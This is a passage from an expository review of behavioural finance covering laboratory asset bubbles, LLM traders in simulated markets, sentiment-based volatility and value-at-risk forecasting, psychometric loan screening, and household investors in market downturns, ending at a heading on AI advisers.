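Real bubbles are hard to study because nobody knows the asset's fundamental value. Smith, Suchanek and Williams solved this problem in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (1988) by creating the asset. In one version, nine people traded shares for 15 periods. Each share paid a random dividend averaging 12 cents a period, plus $1.80 at the end. It was therefore worth 15 × 0.12 + 1.80 = $3.60 at the start, and 12 cents less after each period. The traders' screens displayed this value.

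The only reason to pay more than the displayed value was the hope of reselling at a higher price. Yet 14 of the 22 experiments produced bubbles. The price typically started below value, rose far above it in the middle periods and fell sharply near the end. Bubbles became less common as traders gained experience. Prices tended to rise after periods in which bids outnumbered offers.

Speculation may not fully explain the bubbles. When later experimenters prevented traders from reselling for profit and gave them a second market to trade in, bubbles became rarer but still sometimes formed. Some participants in the original experiments may have traded because they had nothing else to do.

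Duffy and Ünver (2003), in *Asset Price Bubbles and Crashes with Near-Zero-Intelligence Traders*, asked how little psychology a bubble needs. Their simulated traders choose at random whether to buy or sell, and they set the price of each order by the rule

order price = 0.152 × random amount + 0.848 × last period's average price

The random amount lies between zero and about 4.08 times the share's current value. In the first period there is no earlier price, so the average order is about $1.12. It rises to about $2.03, $2.76 and $3.35 over the next three periods, passing the share's value of $3.24 in the fourth. Later the price falls because the random amounts shrink with the share's value and the traders become more likely to sell as the end approaches. The price follows the same hump shape as it does with human traders, although the simulated traders have no hopes, fears or plans to resell.

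Duffy and Ünver chose the numbers in the rule to match the human price and volume paths, so the hump is weak evidence. If the upper limit were twice the fundamental value instead of 4.08 times, prices would settle at the fundamental value. The link between bids and later price changes is a better test because they did not fit it. In the simulations, each bid in excess of the number of offers preceded a price rise of about 3.3 cents. The figures were 3.8 and 2.9 cents in the two human sessions that ended in a crash, but slightly negative in a third session. Near-random traders can therefore also reproduce this detail of the human data.

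### Twenty LLM traders in a call auction

*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) uses LLMs in place of human traders. In most of its markets, 20 copies of one model trade for 20 rounds, after three practice rounds. Each trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. Each round, cash earns 5% interest and a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, which averages 0.7. A share is therefore worth 0.7/0.05 = 14, the amount of cash that would earn 0.7 a round in interest. The market redeems every share for 14 at the end, which keeps the value constant, and the prompt states this value.

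In each round the traders write down their plans, forecast prices and submit orders. A call auction then collects all the orders and finds the single price at which the most shares can change hands. Here is a small invented order book:

| Price | Shares bid for | Shares offered | Demand at this price | Supply at this price | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
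| 15 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 16 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 17 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 18 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Demand at 16 includes the three shares bid for at 16 and the two bid for at 17, since buyers willing to pay 17 would also pay 16. Supply at 16 includes every share offered at 14, 15 or 16. Trading volume is highest at 16, where five shares can trade, so all trades take place at that price. The price is two above the share's value, and every trader sees it before the next round.

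The average price across all the models rose above 14 in the early rounds and later fell. Ouyang and Sui attribute this to several behaviours that resemble those of human investors.

The traders extrapolated from recent returns. When the latest round's return was 10 percentage points higher, they forecast a return about 3.5 points higher over the next two rounds and 4.4 points higher over the next ten, in a regression that controls for differences between traders, rounds and simulations. This does not show that they extrapolated too much. Prices in these markets adjusted gradually, so a trader who expected a rise to continue for a round or two may have been right.

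The evidence for a disposition effect is weaker than Ouyang and Sui's "pronounced" suggests. Traders were 3.9 percentage points more likely to be net sellers when the price was above their average purchase price, or 3.3 points after adjusting for their price forecasts. But the calculation treats the four starting shares as if the trader had bought them at 14. For a trader who has bought nothing since, a "gain" means the price is above fundamental value, which is when a rational trader should sell. This adjustment does not remove the problem, because a trader can expect a higher price next round and still know that the share will pay only 14 in the end.

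Forecasts and trades were closely linked. When a trader's forecast return over two rounds was 10 points higher, the chance of net buying in the next round rose by 3.4 points. Ouyang and Sui contrast this with private investors, whose portfolios respond weakly to their stated expectations. The contrast is plausible, since an LLM doesn't have to log into a brokerage account and doesn't procrastinate. It also writes its forecast just before its order in the same reply, so the forecast directly influences the order. However, the human studies measured portfolios, not the chance of buying, so the sizes of the two effects are not comparable.

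### Prompts that enlarge or shrink a bubble

Ouyang and Sui then added instructions to every trader's prompt that either encouraged or discouraged one of 20 patterns of reasoning. The table gives the results for seven of them, and the benchmark without any such instruction is 16.96. These numbers appear to be average market prices, judging by their size and the table's caption, though the paper sometimes describes them as the strength of each pattern.

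| Pattern | Encouraged | Discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a new era | 22.53 | 14.91 |
| Following momentum | 22.28 | 15.44 |
| Buying to resell at a higher price | 22.02 | 15.44 |
| Extrapolation | 20.15 | 14.73 |
| Herding | 17.06 | 16.46 |
| Disposition effect | 15.22 | 16.45 |
| Loss aversion | 14.09 | 16.80 |

Four of the 20 encouraging prompts raised the price significantly, and nine of the 20 discouraging ones lowered it. Encouraging loss aversion almost eliminated the bubble, probably because traders who feared losses would not pay much more than the redemption value. A bias can therefore make prices more accurate if it offsets another bias. Prompts about herding made almost no difference, which makes sense because traders in this market see past prices but not one another's orders.

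Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require instructions of this kind in commercial trading systems. Those instructions would be harder to write than the experiment's discouraging prompts, which could direct traders to a known value of 14, because nobody knows the correct value of a real share.

### Why another experiment found calmer prices

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, had earlier run nearly the same market and reached a different conclusion. Their markets had 20 copies of one LLM and the same starting portfolios, dividends, interest and redemption value, but lasted 30 rounds. They also ran 19 markets with people. They concluded that LLMs generally price the asset near its value and that researchers should not use them as substitutes for human traders.

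The table shows the mean squared difference between the price and 14. A dash means the study did not test that kind of trader.

| Traders | Ouyang and Sui | Henning and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.001 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 106.0 | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 113.8 | – |
| People | – | 429.8 |

The choice of models explains part of the disagreement. Each study included some models that priced the asset near its value and some that did not, and Llama 3.3 70B, a newer version of the worst model in the table, scored only 0.05. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were tested in both studies and priced the asset far more accurately in the earlier one.

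The two studies' prompts differed, though not always in the expected direction. Ouyang and Sui told the traders that the value was 14, which should have made bubbles smaller. Henning and colleagues left the traders to work out the value, but warned them that shares bought for more than 14 near the end might pay only 14. Their example used a last price of 20. A concrete warning about losses may restrain buying more than a formula does, as the loss-aversion result suggests. Ouyang and Sui also showed each trader only the last three rounds of prices, which may have drawn attention to the trend.

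Henning and colleagues limited how far an order could be from the previous price. In the human version the limit was 20% in either direction. Such a limit slows a bubble but cannot fully explain why the models' markets stayed calm, since people faced the same limit and produced huge bubbles. The calm may also be due to chance, because each model traded in only three markets. When six models traded together, prices stayed near value in two markets and formed a bubble in the third. The companies may also have updated their models under the same names between the two studies. Neither study ran both prompts on the same version of one model, which would test most of these explanations.

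The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Ouyang and Sui had no human markets for comparison, but their worst model typically missed the asset's value by about 11 units, while the average human price in Henning and colleagues' markets missed it by about 21. LLM traders in both studies therefore produced smaller bubbles than those human traders did, even if some of the LLMs were far from rational.

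### How the market's rules change the result

In other markets LLMs have produced bubbles as large as those of people. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, used a market in which nobody places orders. Six traders forecast the next price for 50 periods, and their forecasts set the current price:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

With an average dividend of 3 and an interest rate of 5%, the fundamental value is 3/0.05 = 60. If everybody forecasts 60, the price is 60. If everybody forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so a forecast far above the fundamental value can be nearly correct when everybody shares it. Traders earn more for accurate forecasts, so somebody who keeps forecasting 60 during a bubble earns nothing. In the call auction, by contrast, a trader who avoids overpriced shares is safe.

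Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models and defined a bubble as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row. Four models formed bubbles in every run, and a fifth did so in 40% of runs. Three others forecast 60 or close to it throughout. The remaining seven formed no bubbles, but at least 79% of their traders made biased forecasts. Five of the six human groups in the original experiment had formed bubbles.

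Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, came closest to human behaviour overall. Its bubbles were similar in size to human ones, peaking at about 920 on average against about 790, but they rose faster and collapsed more slowly. Its prices took about 7 periods to peak and 9 more to halve, while prices in the human markets took 16 and 3. When the researchers switched off its step-by-step reasoning, the bubbles disappeared. Saxena and colleagues conclude that a model has to be capable enough to project an accelerating trend, but not so capable that it works out the asset is worth 60 and stays at that price.

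Even capable models did not keep mixed markets stable. When six different models traded together, 52% of 50 runs produced a bubble, sometimes after 25 calm periods, although only two of the models formed bubbles when trading with copies of themselves. The researchers also placed one Gemini-3-Flash trader among five Qwen3-14B traders. Gemini-3-Flash forecast exactly 60 when trading with its copies, but here it soon began following the trend and predicting the others' forecasts. It earned about 536 points a period against their 388, and the bubbles became sharper. Testing a model only with copies of itself is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a market with other models.

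LLM traders can also do worse than people. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tests them in an older kind of laboratory market, in which buyers and sellers post offers. Prices were further from the level where supply equals demand than they had been with human traders. Claims that LLMs are more or less rational than human traders therefore have to specify the kind of market.

The market's rules also affect the statistical regularities. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) describes a simple trading rule fitted to decisions by DeepSeek and GPT-4o. The rule follows trends, imitates other traders and sells after gains. Returns looked like a bell curve when orders moved the price moderately, but had fat tails when the same orders moved it more strongly. A simulation can therefore produce fat tails because of how strongly orders move prices, with no change in how the traders make decisions.

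### Herding with and without copying

LLM traders can also act together without copying anyone. Copies of the same model with similar prompts often make similar decisions, much as separate investors react alike to the same announcement. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of LLM trading research, reports that studies testing for copying disagree. In Federal Reserve experiments, LLMs herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. In another study, models largely copied any analyst's rating that appeared in a report, even a fake one. The source of the information may matter, since a rating in a report looks more like evidence than another trader's choice does. The survey also describes TwinMarket, a simulation of up to 1,000 LLM investors, in which optimistic beliefs spread and created self-fulfilling bubbles.

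A price can coordinate investors even if none of them watches the others. Liu, Qiu and Guo (2026), in *Collective Criticality through Adaptive Investor-Market Feedback*, model investors who become more bullish when returns are good, while their average mood pushes returns in the same direction. Let W be the average mood, from −1 (extremely bearish) to 1 (extremely bullish). Near neutrality it changes according to

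rate of change of W = G × W − u × W³ + noise, with G = aβ/α − K

Here, a measures how strongly investors respond to returns, β how strongly returns respond to mood, and α how quickly returns fade. K is the strength of feedback needed to overcome investors' tendency to revert to neutral, and u is a positive constant that limits how extreme the mood can become.

If G is negative, a burst of optimism dies away. If G is positive, the neutral state is unstable, and the mood settles near √(G/u) or −√(G/u). With u equal to 1, raising G from 0 to 0.01 moves the stable mood from 0 to 0.1, but raising it from 0.01 to 0.04 only moves it to 0.2. A small change in G near the threshold can therefore shift the whole crowd's mood steeply but continuously. Recovery from a disturbance also slows near the threshold, taking a time proportional to 1/|G|.

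Liu and colleagues compared the theory with the Baker–Wurgler sentiment index and American share returns. They report that the size of market moves grew with the square root of the distance above the estimated threshold, as the model predicts. They acknowledge that the data do not rule out causes other than feedback.

The comparison also cannot show whether the model explains market falls that follow high sentiment, because it tests the size of large market moves regardless of direction. In the simplified model, returns have the same sign as mood, so optimism goes with rising prices until random noise pushes the crowd to the other side. But in the historical episodes that motivate the paper, the bear markets of 1968–1970 and 2022, high sentiment came before a fall.

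### Returns after a record high

Hashimoto and colleagues used LLMs to reproduce a more specific pattern, the tendency in real markets for returns to be lower after a share has been close to its all-time high. Their simulation started with 1,000 traders of the older kind, which mix value, trend and noise. They replaced up to five of these with traders that used a small LLM, Llama 3.1 8B, to choose whether to buy or sell. Ordinary formulas still set the price of each order, because LLMs are unreliable at arithmetic. The LLM traders placed larger orders so that so few of them could affect the market.

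They measured the pattern with the regression

later price / current price = constant + β × (current price / all-time high)

A negative β means that returns are lower after prices have been near the high. The table shows β for ten-day returns, in tenths. For the simulations, it gives the average and standard deviation across five trials.

| Data | β | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 18 Japanese shares | −0.73 | – |
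| No LLM traders | −0.01 | 0.76 |
| One LLM trader | −0.67 | 0.78 |
| Three LLM traders | −0.32 | 0.52 |
| Five LLM traders | −1.31 | 1.90 |

The average moved in the right direction, but the trials varied widely. Over five trials, the average for five LLM traders was only about 1.5 standard errors from zero (standard error about 0.85). The effect also did not grow steadily with the number of LLM traders.

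In one trial, five of these traders sold 291 times and bought 102 times when the price was at a new high. Hashimoto and colleagues link this to loss aversion, with the record price as a reference point. A simpler possible explanation is the prompt, which listed the all-time high among the market data and instructed traders to keep a balanced portfolio and to sell if they felt they held a lot of stock. A rising price increases the share of a portfolio held in stock, so a trader who followed these instructions would tend to sell near a high.

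### Whether LLM traders are repeating the textbook

Like Centaur, LLM traders may have learned the published results. Their training text includes finance textbooks and accounts of the Smith–Suchanek–Williams market, so an LLM that buys when the price is rising may be copying descriptions of how investors behave in bubbles.

Ouyang and Sui give three reasons to think the models are doing more than repeating text. Some regularities, such as prices rising after bids exceed offers, come from interaction among many traders and do not appear in any single reply. Prompts changed the bubbles in predictable directions. The models also differed greatly from one another, which would be surprising if they were all repeating the same text.

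None of these reasons is decisive. Duffy and Ünver's near-random traders also produced the link between bids and later prices, so that link does not require any particular reasoning. A model that had only read about momentum trading could still follow an instruction to chase momentum. Models also differ in the texts they learn from and in their later training, so they may well repeat different parts of the same literature.

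Saxena and colleagues tested for recall by giving each model the instructions of their experiment and asking which study it was and what had happened. The models o3, Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 showed signs of recognising both the experiment and its main result. Gemini-3-Flash also referred to the pricing formula, which its instructions did not contain. None of the models recalled how high the human bubbles had risen, and Qwen3-14B, the best match for people, showed no sign of recognition. Qwen3-14B is therefore unlikely to have copied the 2008 experiment directly, but a model can learn the general pattern of a boom and crash without recalling any particular study.

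A model of traders is more credible if it predicts what happens when the market rules change. Duffy and Ünver applied their near-random traders to other laboratory designs that experimenters had introduced to prevent bubbles. They found that the model still matched the human results well without being adjusted to these designs. Ouyang and Sui tested their LLM traders under a single set of market rules and ran no human markets of their own for comparison.

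## Do psychological measures improve risk assessment?

Unlike a forecast of a share's return, a forecast of its risk only has to get the size of the price movement right, not the direction. Measures of mood may suit this task because anxious or divided investors could move prices sharply in either direction. Lenders also need to estimate how likely a borrower is to miss payments, and financial advisers need to judge whether a client will sell everything when prices fall. Psychological measures have improved some of these assessments, but the gains depend heavily on the baseline used for comparison and sometimes on a few unusual days or borrowers.

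### How to forecast volatility and value-at-risk

Volatility is the typical size of price movements, usually expressed as the standard deviation of returns. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers estimate it, often by adding up the squares of a day's five-minute returns:

realised variance = r₁² + r₂² + … + r₇₈²

If the price moves by 0.1% in each of the 78 five-minute periods of an American trading day, the realised variance is 78 × 0.1² = 0.78, and the day's volatility is √0.78, or about 0.88%.

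Because volatility clusters, the usual baseline, the heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) model, forecasts tomorrow's variance from its recent past:

variance(t+1) = b₀ + b₁ × today's variance + b₂ × past week's average + b₃ × past month's average

This simple model is hard to beat. *Forecasting U.S. equity market volatility with attention and sentiment to the economy* (Halousková and Lyócsa, 2025) fitted it in logarithms to 404 large American companies, and in-sample it explained an average of 57% of the variation in the next day's volatility. By comparison, Campbell and Thompson's valuation ratios explained less than 1% of the variation in monthly market returns.

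Researchers score volatility forecasts by squared error or by QLIKE, which depends on the ratio r of the actual variance to the forecast:

QLIKE = r − ln(r) − 1

The loss is 0.31 when the variance is twice the forecast and 0.19 when it is half the forecast, so underestimating risk gives a larger loss than overestimating it by the same factor. Squared error gives most weight to the few days with very high variance, because the errors on those days are also very large.

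Value-at-risk (VaR) turns a volatility forecast into a loss threshold. A portfolio's 5% daily VaR is the loss it should exceed on only 5% of days. If a $100,000 portfolio has a forecast daily volatility of 1.2% and its returns follow a bell curve, the VaR is 1.645 × 1.2% × $100,000, or about $1,970. Real returns have fatter tails, so practical models often estimate the tail separately.

The basic check counts breaches, the days on which the loss exceeded the limit. A 5% VaR should have 12 or 13 breaches over 250 days. But the count doesn't detect clustering, so a limit that never changed could pass with 12 breaches in the same month. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) identifies clustering as a particular danger in crises, when several unpredicted losses in a row can use up a firm's capital. *On Quantile Regression Forests for Modelling Mixed-Frequency and Longitudinal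 Data* (2025) describes Peter Christoffersen's stricter test, which also checks whether breaches are independent.

When two models both pass these tests, the tests cannot show which is better, as *Time-Series Foundation AI Model for Value-at-Risk Forecasting* (2024) notes. A score can rank them. One common score gives a penalty of 0.95 for each dollar of loss beyond the 5% VaR limit, and 0.05 for each dollar by which the limit exceeded the loss. A model that avoids every breach by setting very high limits therefore scores badly too.

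### Why mood might predict volatility better than returns

If traders knew that a share would rise tomorrow, they would buy it today and the rise would happen early. Knowing that its price will be volatile tomorrow gives them no reason to buy or sell the share, so volatility can remain predictable. Excited buyers and frightened sellers push the price in opposite directions, but both increase trading volume, as Tetlock's results showed. *Social Media Emotions and Market Behavior* (2024) cites two older studies that linked the number of posts on internet message boards to volatility but not to returns.

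Whether the mood is positive or negative still matters somewhat. In Halousková and Lyócsa's in-sample estimates, a 1% rise in the negativity of tweets was associated with about 0.19% higher volatility, and a 1% rise in positivity with about 0.12% lower volatility.

The persistence of volatility also makes it hard for sentiment scores to improve risk forecasts. Yesterday's volatility already reflects yesterday's mood, and the VIX reflects options traders' fears about the coming month. A sentiment score improves the forecast only if it contains information that these two measures lack.

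### Adding sentiment to a volatility forecast

Halousková and Lyócsa used FinBERT to measure sentiment in more than two million tweets and 6,660 newspaper articles, both towards the stock market and towards ten regular economic announcements, such as interest-rate decisions and job figures. They estimated each model on a moving window of 1,000 days and tested it on about five later years, mostly from February 2016 to February 2021. Their best method fits many small regressions, each with a different pair of extra inputs, and combines the forecasts of those that have recently done well. The table compares several models with the HAR baseline.

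| Model | Average reduction in squared error | Stocks on which it beat HAR |
|---|---|---|
| Combined regressions, price data only | −0.14% | 55% |
| HAR plus general market sentiment | 8.62% | 99% |
| Combined regressions with sentiment | 12.74% | 99% |
| Random forest with sentiment | −2.15% | 49% |
| Combined regressions with sentiment, most volatile 10% of days | 14.99% | 99% |
| Combined regressions with sentiment, other 90% of days | −1.38% | 28% |

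The combined regressions did not beat HAR on average when they used only price data, so the 12.74% gain came from sentiment, not the method. Nearly all of the gain came on volatile days, which by these figures accounted for roughly 86% of the baseline's squared error. On ordinary days the sentiment model was slightly worse.

Halousková and Lyócsa identified the volatile days afterwards, so the difference in results between those days and the rest is hard to interpret. A model whose forecasts were simply higher than HAR's would also look better on days chosen for high variance and worse on the others. They suggest using sentiment only in turbulent periods, but a forecaster would first have to predict those periods.

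The gain is also much smaller on error measures that extreme days do not dominate. Under QLIKE, the best model used a measure of attention to the stock market and no sentiment, and it improved on HAR by 1.04%. The combined regressions with sentiment still beat HAR for 63% of stocks. Even under squared error, for 76% of stocks a statistical test could not rule out that HAR was as good as the sentiment model. The 404 companies also shared one set of sentiment scores and one market history, including the 2020 crash, so their results are far from independent. None of the baselines included the VIX.

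Lis, Ślepaczuk and Sakowski (2026) did test the VIX in *Information Flow and Market Risk*, a separate study from their work on Apple's shares. They forecast the volatility of 11 large companies' shares over horizons of 1, 5 and 22 days, for 33 combinations of company and horizon. They scored *New York Times* articles from 2000 to 2022 with ModernFinBERT, a more recent classifier of financial text. The last three columns show the change in average QLIKE compared with HAR, so a positive number means a worse forecast.

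| Forecast | Combinations where it beat HAR | 1 day | 5 days | 22 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR plus VIX | 18 of 33 | +44% | +52% | +38% |
| HAR plus the AAII survey | 2 of 33 | +32% | +48% | +52% |
| HAR plus news sentiment | 2 of 33 | +53% | +84% | +37% |
| Last known volatility, unchanged | 13 of 33 | −2% | −5% | −33% |

Adding the VIX improved forecasts in more than half of the combinations but made them worse on average, because the declines were larger than the improvements. News sentiment helped only for two companies at the longest horizon, and in both cases repeating the last known volatility helped more.

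This result is weaker evidence against sentiment than it looks, because the forecast target left sentiment little room to help. Lis and colleagues forecast volatility measured over a trailing window of 252 trading days. At the one-day horizon, 250 of those days had already passed at the time of the forecast, so news could hardly have changed the value. Halousková and Lyócsa forecast the variance of the next day alone, which is a fairer test of whether sentiment helps predict volatility.

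The news scores were also doubtful. When ChatGPT independently labelled 2,700 of the articles, it agreed with ModernFinBERT on 57.7% of them. ChatGPT labelled 62.9% as neutral, so labelling every article neutral would have matched it more often than ModernFinBERT did. Lis and colleagues acknowledge that noise in the scores may have hidden a real effect. Their results resemble the other study's in that news sentiment did less badly in turbulent periods, when it beat HAR in 10 combinations, than in calm periods, when it beat HAR in 2.

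Kong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Narrative Semantics for Financial Volatility Forecasting*, converted each day's news into vectors with a series of models, each trained only on text from at least a year earlier to avoid look-ahead bias. They report that their network consistently beat existing baselines. But the vectors represent everything in the news, so the result is evidence that text improves forecasts, not that mood in particular does.

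### Disagreement and "emotional vulnerability"

A united crowd and a divided one can have the same average mood. If a bullish post counts as +1 and a bearish one as −1, the standard deviation of the posts is a simple measure of disagreement. It is 1 for an even split, 0.6 for a nine-to-one split, and 0 when all the posts agree.

Disagreement on Stocktwits rose sharply in the crash of early 2020, according to *Inside the Mind of Investors During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), but a measure that rises during a crash may not warn of one. Cookson and Niessner found that disagreement on the site predicted unusual trading volume, which is closer to a forecast, but of trading rather than losses. *Social contagion and asset prices* (2021), a study of r/wallstreetbets, suggests that risk is linked to consensus instead. It found that the part of users' sentiment that earlier posts and prices could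 predict was associated with greater volatility.

Chen, Chen, Zhang and Zheng, a Chinese team, published a risk measure called emotional vulnerability in *Risk Sciences* in 2026. It is based on the idea that agreement among investors is dangerous. KeAi's *AI and network science for emotional risk measurement in stock markets* (2026), a summary by the journal's publisher, describes the method. The team used a language model called M3E to convert millions of posts from forums about Chinese shares into vectors. For each share, they built a network linking posts with similar opinions, then measured the network's Ricci curvature, a quantity from geometry.

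A common version of curvature for two linked points x and y is

curvature = 1 − W/d

where d is the distance between the points and W is the average distance needed to move x's neighbours onto y's. If five posts all resemble one another, x and y share most of their neighbours, W is 0.25 and the curvature is 0.75. If x and y are the only link between two separate camps, and each has two other neighbours in its own camp, W is 1.67 and the curvature is −0.67. High curvature therefore indicates a crowd with one opinion. The authors regard such a crowd as fragile, presumably because it can change its mind all at once.

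They report that shares with high emotional vulnerability tended to fall or become unstable, and that portfolios of emotionally stable shares earned more. The difference remained after they controlled for the direction of sentiment and for the five factors (such as company size and profitability) that researchers commonly use to explain returns.

That is a test of returns, though, against a baseline model of returns. Showing that the measure improves risk assessment would require adding it to a HAR or VaR model and finding a lower forecast error. The result is also odd for a risk measure, since the fragile shares earned less instead of offering a reward for risk. Overpricing explains this more naturally, because a share that is popular on a forum may be too expensive.

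*Is It All About Noise?* links sentiment directly to VaR, using forum posts about 100 companies listed in Shenzhen from 2016 to 2022. Stronger sentiment was associated with a higher VaR at first and a lower one seven days later. The reversal is consistent with a temporary change in mood, but a lender or fund manager would still need to know whether adding sentiment to a VaR model reduces breaches on later data. The evidence on crash warnings has the same gap. The Wagner and Metzler index had a stronger effect in falling markets, but nobody could identify those markets until they had ended.

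### Personality tests for loan applicants

Banks normally predict default from a person's borrowing record, which many small-business owners in poorer countries do not have. The Entrepreneurial Finance Lab (EFL) developed a questionnaire on personality, intelligence and integrity as an alternative. *Psychometrics as a Tool to Improve Credit Information* (Arráiz, Bruhn and Stucchi, 2016) evaluated it at Peru's fifth-largest commercial bank, where applicants for loans averaging $3,855 completed the 45-minute questionnaire between March 2012 and August 2013.

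The baseline was the bank's usual credit score. The bank offered a loan to anyone who passed either the score or the test, so the researchers could see how people repaid when one method would have refused them. The table shows the share of borrowers who were more than 90 days late with any lender during the following year.

| Usual score | EFL test | With a credit history | Without a credit history |
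|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Accepted | 14.5% | 20.7% |
| Accepted | Rejected | 23.1% | 20.0% |
| Rejected | Accepted | 43.7% | 16.6% |

For people with a credit history, the test added information to the usual score but could not replace it. Among borrowers whom the usual score accepted, those who failed the test were 8.6 percentage points more likely to fall behind. But 43.7% of the people whom only the test accepted paid late.

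Arráiz and colleagues do not report an AUC, but their rates and group sizes allow a rough calculation for people with a credit history whom the usual score accepted. Applying the test's pass mark would have rejected about 66% of those who later fell behind and 53% of those who did not. Used as a yes-or-no rule, the test therefore has an AUC of about 0.57, only slightly better than guessing. Refusing everybody who failed would have cut the late-payment rate from 19.3% to 14.5%, but the bank would have lost 55% of these customers, most of whom paid on time. The full score may distinguish late payers better than a single pass mark does.

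The main results may also have look-ahead bias, because they use scores that EFL recalculated after adapting its model to this bank's data. If the adaptation used the repayment records of the same people, the new scores partly reflected the outcomes they were meant to predict. The original scores, from a model built on African borrowers, gave a weaker result for the test as a second screen.

The evidence for lending to people without a credit history is much weaker than the study's conclusion suggests. Arráiz and colleagues conclude that the bank could lend to such people if they passed the test, even when the usual score rejected them, without raising its risk. Only 16 people without a credit history passed the test but were rejected by the usual score. The published standard errors suggest that only about 12 of them had a repayment record, of whom two paid late. The data are compatible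 with a late-payment rate 18 percentage points higher than that of other borrowers without a credit history, but also with a lower rate. Among people without a credit history whom the usual score accepted, the test made almost no difference (20.7% against 20.0%).

*Are Psychometric Tools a Viable Screening Method*, a follow-up by Arraiz, Bruhn and colleagues (2017), reports more encouraging results. The test increased borrowing without worsening repayment, though not among applicants who already had a credit history. Most of the new loans came from other lenders, which is good for the borrowers but weakens a bank's incentive to pay for the test.

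### Faking and fairness

Loan applicants have a reason to give the answers they think the bank wants. This is a problem mainly if some people exaggerate more than others, especially if those most willing to lie about their honesty are also the least willing to repay. If everyone exaggerated equally, the ranking of applicants would stay the same and the bank could raise its pass mark.

The Peruvian applicants took the test to get real loans, so the results reflect any faking during the pilot, but not the coaching that may follow once people learn which answers succeed. A lender could watch for coaching by checking whether average scores rise while repayment stays the same.

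An intelligence test may partly measure schooling, so a poor applicant with little education might fail it and still be a reliable borrower. To assess fairness, a lender could check whether the same score implies the same default rate for men and women, or for different regions. It could also check whether the test wrongly refuses the same share of good borrowers in each group. When default rates differ between groups, an imperfect score generally cannot pass both checks, so the lender has to choose which definition of fairness matters more. Arráiz and colleagues found that their results held after they controlled for applicants' characteristics. This suggests that the test is not just a substitute for those characteristics, but it does not show that its errors fall equally on each group.

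Scoring applicants without psychological tests isn't neutral either. In Peru, the usual credit score for somebody who has never borrowed depends mainly on demographic information, so even a mediocre psychological test of the applicant could be fairer than a judgement about people of her age and district.

### An investor's own tolerance for risk

An adviser can ask a client how she would react if her savings fell by 20%, or infer her tolerance from what she owns. The inference usually relies on a standard model of portfolio choice, in which an investor with risk aversion γ holds this fraction of her money in shares:

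fraction in shares = expected return above the safe rate / (γ × variance)

Suppose an investor holds 60% of her portfolio in shares, whose annual volatility is 18%, and expects them to earn five percentage points more than a safe asset. Her risk aversion, γ, is then 0.05 / (0.6 × 0.18²), or about 2.6. If she expects only three points more, γ is about 1.5. It is therefore impossible to tell from her holdings alone whether she is more willing to take risks or more optimistic about returns.

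The formula can also give a different γ when she has made no decision. If shares fall by 30% and she does not trade, they make up 51% of her portfolio, and her estimated γ rises to 3.0 as if she had become more cautious. A machine-learning model can avoid this error by using her trades instead of her holdings, but many investors trade too rarely to provide much information.

Questionnaires can reach people who have never traded, but the answers are noisy. If ten questions measured the same trait, each as noisily as Tversky and Kahneman's gambles (a correlation of 0.55 between sessions), their combined reliability would be about 0.92, so a longer questionnaire would largely solve the noise problem. However, imagining a loss would still be different from suffering one. Self-declared experts were also more likely to panic sell, which is a reason to distrust how people describe themselves.

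It is unclear which method better predicts behaviour when markets fall. A fair test would take both measures before a fall and compare how well each predicts who sells, with age, wealth and past trading as the baseline. Records probably have the advantage for investors who have lived through an earlier crash. New investors have no such record, and a questionnaire may not fill the gap. In the Peruvian results, the EFL test clearly added information only for people who already had a record.

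### Household investors in a falling market

Risk models sometimes assume that small investors panic and make a crash worse. Baudino, Metzler and colleagues (2025), in *The role of household investors in market downturns*, tested this assumption for the European Central Bank with data on investment funds in the euro area. Households now own as much of the area's equity and high-yield bond funds as its main institutional investors combined.

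One study classified each fund by the group that held most of it and compared money flows in the ten days before and after the start of four episodes of stress: the trade tensions of 2018, the COVID-19 outbreak, the Russian invasion of Ukraine and the American tariff announcement of April 2025. In all four, funds held mainly by foreign or institutional investors had significantly larger outflows than household funds. In 2018, for example, the outflow from foreign-held funds was larger than that from household funds by about 0.9% of the funds' assets. In 2025, households were also more inclined to reinvest once the American government paused the tariffs.

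Baudino and colleagues explain that households usually save for the long term and do not borrow to invest, whereas an institution that has borrowed may have to sell when its lender demands more collateral. Households can therefore hold on through a crash without being especially calm. Many save a fixed amount every month, and somebody who never looks at her account will also hold on. An adviser who interpreted her inaction as a high tolerance for risk could be badly wrong.

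Two groups did not fit the pattern. Flows from households that invested through funds of funds, which hold shares in other funds, were similar to those of other investors, perhaps because the managers of those funds trade more actively and borrow. The mood of speculative traders on Reddit followed share prices more closely in periods of stress, which may indicate herding. Baudino and colleagues consider these traders' influence in the euro area limited at present.

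The result held in four different episodes, which is strong evidence against the claim that small investors always amplify a crash. But each window covered only about 20 days, and the data are for funds owned mostly by households, not for individual households. A fall lasting a year or more would test small investors' patience harder.

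## Do AI advisers correct investors' biases or repeat them?

An automated adviser could protect investors from their own mistakes, or make similar mistakes and repeat them to every client. The evidence differs by type of adviser. Older programs that build portfolios by fixed rules have reduced some biases in real accounts. LLMs answer many probability questions correctly, but several choose between gains and losses much as people do, and their advice depends heavily on what clients say about themselves.

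### Sixteen questions for twelve models

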